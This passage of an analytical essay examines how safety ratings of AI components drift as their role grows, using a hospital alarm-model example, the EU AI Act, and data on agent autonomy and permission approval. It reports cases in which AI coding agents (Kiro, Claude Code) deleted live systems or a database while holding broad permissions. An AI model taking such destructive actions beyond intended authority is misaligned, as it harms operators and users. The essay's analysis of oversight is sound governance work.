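- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new provider. The European Union's 2026 regulation specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The 2024 Act already exempted such providers from handing over documents, and the new wording also exempts them from cooperating.

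The exemption is fair to a supplier that never intended a medical use and has no medical evidence to share. But suppliers of general-purpose products have every reason to claim it, since this takes only a sentence in the terms of use. A hospital that turns an office tool into a medical one could then take on all the provider's duties with no right, under the paragraph containing the exemption, to the documents it needs. Another paragraph of Article 25 may help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model built into it to agree in writing on the necessary information and access, and it has no matching exemption. But a single hospital may struggle to get such an agreement from a large AI company.

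| Change | IEC 61508 and DO-178C | FDA rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer updates the model | Impact analysis | New application if the effect could be significant, unless an approved plan covers it | New assessment of a high-risk system if the change is a substantial modification |
| Conditions of use shift | Review if somebody reports it, or moves the software to another aircraft type | Depends on complaints and monitoring | Depends on monitoring, for high-risk systems |
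| Users rely on it more | No specific trigger | No specific trigger | No specific trigger |
| Somebody grants new permissions | Impact analysis, if people treat it as a modification | New application if the manufacturer changes the intended use | New assessment, perhaps with a new provider |

The AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it, and to suspend it and tell the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Monitoring could reveal that conditions have changed or that people rely on the system too much. However, the duty doesn't apply to systems outside the high-risk class, so a tool with a low rating gets the least monitoring even when its role has grown.

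The EU AI Act's transitional rules have a similar gap. If a supplier puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the high-risk duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design, even if users come to rely on the system more.

### A hospital model that takes on more

Suppose a supplier sells a hospital a language model that summarises the alarms from bedside monitors. Later the model ranks the alarms by urgency, and later still it silences those it classifies as false. In each case the worst outcome is that a patient dies because nobody responds to a real alarm. The Pentagon's standard would not bind a civilian hospital, but its matrix can still show how the model's authority grows.

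| What the model does | MIL-STD-882E | IEC 62304 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the night's alarms for the next shift | Category 4, index 3 | Class A | Probably not high-risk |
| Ranks current alarms, and nurses start at the top | Category 3, index 2; or category 2, index 1 if there is no adequate backup | Class C, unless the bedside alarm still brings a nurse in time | Almost certainly high-risk |
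| Silences some alarms | Category 1 or 2, index 1 | Class C | High-risk |

While the model only summarises, every alarm still sounds and a nurse responds to it. If the summary omits an alarm, the next shift knows a little less but still has the monitors and the full log. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which puts the model in Class A. Under the AI Act, the summary counts as user assistance as long as its failure would not endanger anyone.

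The software's safety class is harder to assign once the model ranks patients. If it puts a patient with falling oxygen at the bottom of the list, the bedside alarm still sounds, but the nurses are busy with the patients at the top. Whether the software is in Class A or Class C depends on whether the nurses would leave those patients to answer the alarm. For the AI Act, the software's purpose now includes deciding who needs help first. Software that guides urgent treatment normally needs an outside assessment under EU device law, and that requirement makes it high-risk under the Act.

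Silencing the alarm removes the safeguard that made the low rating possible. A separate conventional program that sounded any serious alarm again after 30 seconds would move the model from category 1 to category 2, but the index would stay at 1. Under IEC 62304, the same program might justify a lower class, but only if it ran outside the software under assessment and 30 seconds was soon enough.

If the supplier adds ranking as a new feature, IEC 62304 requires it to analyse whether the change creates new hazards, so the class should rise. But a ward manager could get much the same result by adding "put the most urgent first" to the hospital's written instructions for the model. The supplier would see no change to its product, so it would have nothing to analyse. The new instruction may also make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

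Permission to silence alarms is easier to spot, because somebody has to let the model's account send commands to the alarm system. That request should lead to a new hazard analysis, though an IT department might treat it as routine. If the system is already high-risk, the new purpose makes the change a substantial modification.

The most dangerous change might happen while the model is still only summarising. Suppose the nurses find the summaries so good that they ask for one every ten minutes and stop going to each alarm. The software, instructions and permissions haven't changed, but the rating was based on nurses going to each alarm. No event would force the supplier or the hospital to assign a new rating. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to collect user feedback, but nurses who are happy with the summaries rarely complain.

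The number of a model's errors that go uncaught depends on its role, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the ward has four alarms a day that need an immediate response, and the model mishandles one in 200 of them. It then makes about seven serious errors a year in every role. If nurses respond to the alarms themselves and miss only one in 100, an error by the model and a miss by a nurse coincide about once in 14 years, assuming the two are independent. If the model ranks the alarms and nurses catch nine in ten of its errors, one goes uncaught about every 16 months. If the model silences alarms and nothing sounds them again, all seven errors go uncaught each year.

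### How quickly permissions and trust grow

Hospitals have published little on this, but coding assistants provide good data because their suppliers can record each action. Many of these assistants are agents, meaning models with tools for actions such as running a program or sending a message.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work between human inputs lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest stretches grew much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration exceeded by only one stretch in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat.

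The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this to mean that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that experienced users were also gaining trust and setting more ambitious tasks. A rule that requires reassessment only after a model update would miss the growth that came from these changes in use.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners, so many may have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The data come from one company and mostly concern programming, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

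*AI Agent Autonomy*, by the analytics vendor jellyfishresearch, reports longer runs with the same product. It found that one turn in 1,000 lasted at least 94 minutes, and that people had little involvement in 83 per cent of those turns. But running time can overstate how much the agent does. One agent in the sample ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

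Agents are also doing more consequential work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or monitoring live systems, grew from 14 to 21 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. On average, the agent took about ten actions for each human instruction.

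In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute separates an agent's autonomy, which depends on how people configure it, from its action space, which depends on its tools. For example, a hospital model that can only read alarms cannot silence one, however long it runs. Stein classified 177,436 published tools and estimated their use from downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of estimated use. Most of the growth came from general tools, such as those for controlling a browser or a whole computer. The shift is large, but the exact shares are uncertain because downloads don't show how often agents called each tool.

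Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, but users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they seem to check plans more carefully than single commands. By June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

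The supplier can also change the component's role. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, replacing a person's approval of each action, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users who had chosen their own default kept it. The automated check may well be the better safeguard, since people rarely refused an action. But a company whose safety analysis relied on a person confirming every action would have to redo the analysis, even though neither its staff nor the model had changed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

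Research on permissions points to the same weakness in human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could spend, send, delete or read. They mostly chose the option "ask", and when an agent's overreach succeeded, it was usually because they had approved the action at the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were. A rating that depends on supervision therefore assumes a level of attention that may vary over the course of a week.

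### An agent with access to a live system

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a live system. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers.

Amazon blames the interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denies that AI caused it. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. According to a spokesperson quoted by The Stack, Kiro normally requests authorisation before acting, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The Decoder reports that Amazon also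 called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

For someone assigning a criticality level, the two accounts are similar, because in both an agent acted with more authority than anyone had planned for. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the same system. But a broad role gives an agent many more ways to do harm than it gives a script, because the agent chooses its own steps instead of following written ones. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible fix under either account.

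The harm was small, and few engineers would have rated a tool for viewing bills as safety-related. The same mistake would be far more serious at the hospital, where the model might inherit permission to silence alarms from the account of the technician who installed it.

In another case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code handle changes to a website from start to finish. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that a setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and it deleted the live site along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support and wrote that he had over-relied on the agent. This case involved two of the four changes, because the conditions had shifted and the user had stopped checking.

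### Rating the permissions

One proposed solution is to base the level on what the agent is allowed to do, largely regardless of which model it uses. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests scoring autonomy by inspecting the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of testing the agent in action. At the hospital, permission to read alarms might be assigned Class A and permission to silence them Class C. An administrator who let the agent silence alarms would then know immediately that more work was required.

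This is probably the easiest fix, because the hospital needs no information about the model's training. The main work is keeping the list of permissions accurate. Permissions also tend to accumulate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, finds that few systems in the literature let users edit or revoke permissions they have already granted, though most of the commercial agents it examined do.

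A list of permissions can also understate what an agent can do. Anthropic found that 5 per cent of command-line users let its agent run any command. Another 43 per cent had rules that looked narrower, such as permission to run Python programs, but allowed almost as much, because an agent that can write and run any program can do nearly everything its account allows. Permissions this broad should be assigned the level that fits the worst thing the account can do. Permissions don't measure how much people rely on a component, and nurses could come to depend on a model that has only read access.

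### Rating for the widest foreseeable role

A supplier could also rate the summariser from the start as if it ranked and silenced alarms. The level would then still be right after any of these changes, even if nobody noticed them. The AI Act's related concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, such as nurses relying on a good summary.

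Rating a model for roles it might foreseeably take on later raises costs for customers who never expand its role. If 5 hospitals in 100 ever let it silence alarms, the other 95 pay for Class C work they do not need. Some would refuse and paste their alarm logs into a general chatbot that has no rating. People could also disagree about what is foreseeable. In 2024, few hospital suppliers would have expected a language model to operate other software by itself.

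Still, this approach encourages suppliers that want a low level to make the wider role impossible, for example by leaving out any connection through which the model could send a command. Such a technical limit is much better evidence that the role will stay narrow than a sentence in the terms of use. Technical limits work less well against reliance, because they cannot stop a nurse from trusting a summary.

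### Setting triggers for reassessment

A third repair is to decide in advance which events or measurements will prompt a review of the rating. A new permission, a new ward or a new version of the model are obvious triggers, but a change in reliance needs a numerical threshold. Suppose nurses make 200 choices a week with the ranked list and depart from the model's order in 10 per cent of them, or about 20. The hospital could call for a review after any week with fewer than eight departures. If nothing had changed and the choices were independent, this would happen less than once in 20 years. If the true rate fell to 2 per cent, the first week at that rate would usually trigger a review.

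The trigger would not show why nurses were departing from the list less often. The model might have improved, or the nurses might have stopped thinking about the list. The hospital could find out by planting a few errors, though this would take staff time and lose some goodwill. The hospital also has to compare current behaviour with the behaviour on which the original rating relied. If it resets its baseline every month, the rate of departures can fall from 10 to 2 per cent over a year without setting off the trigger.

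Triggers also cost money when they work, and each one can delay a useful improvement while engineers redo the analysis. If three reviews in a row leave the level unchanged, a hospital will be tempted to loosen the limits.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, goes furthest. The developer attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in its safety case, the argument that the product is acceptably safe. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit. If the measurement goes past that limit, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to correct the product or the argument.

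The summariser's low rating depends on the claim that nurses respond promptly to alarms even when the summary leaves them out. The hospital could measure the response time for those alarms. If it rose from 40 seconds to 90, the claim would be failing, and the supplier could find out before a patient was hurt. Of the four repairs, only this one directly tests the reason for the rating, and it can detect growing reliance on the summary even when the software has not changed.

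With the figures used earlier, one ward would have only about seven such omissions among its urgent alarms each year, too few to show a trend. A supplier with data from 100 wards would have about 700. But hospitals would have to record response times in the same way and share them, and someone would have to check the logs for what the summaries had left out. For a cheap summarising tool, this work could cost more than the original development.

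An indicator also covers only claims that somebody wrote down. If the safety case left out the claim that nurses go to each alarm, nobody would measure whether they still do. The supplier has a conflict of interest too, because a failed indicator may oblige it to pay for Class C work on a product it has already sold at a Class A price. An outside assessor should therefore approve the indicators and their limits before the first sale, when the supplier does not yet know which will fail.
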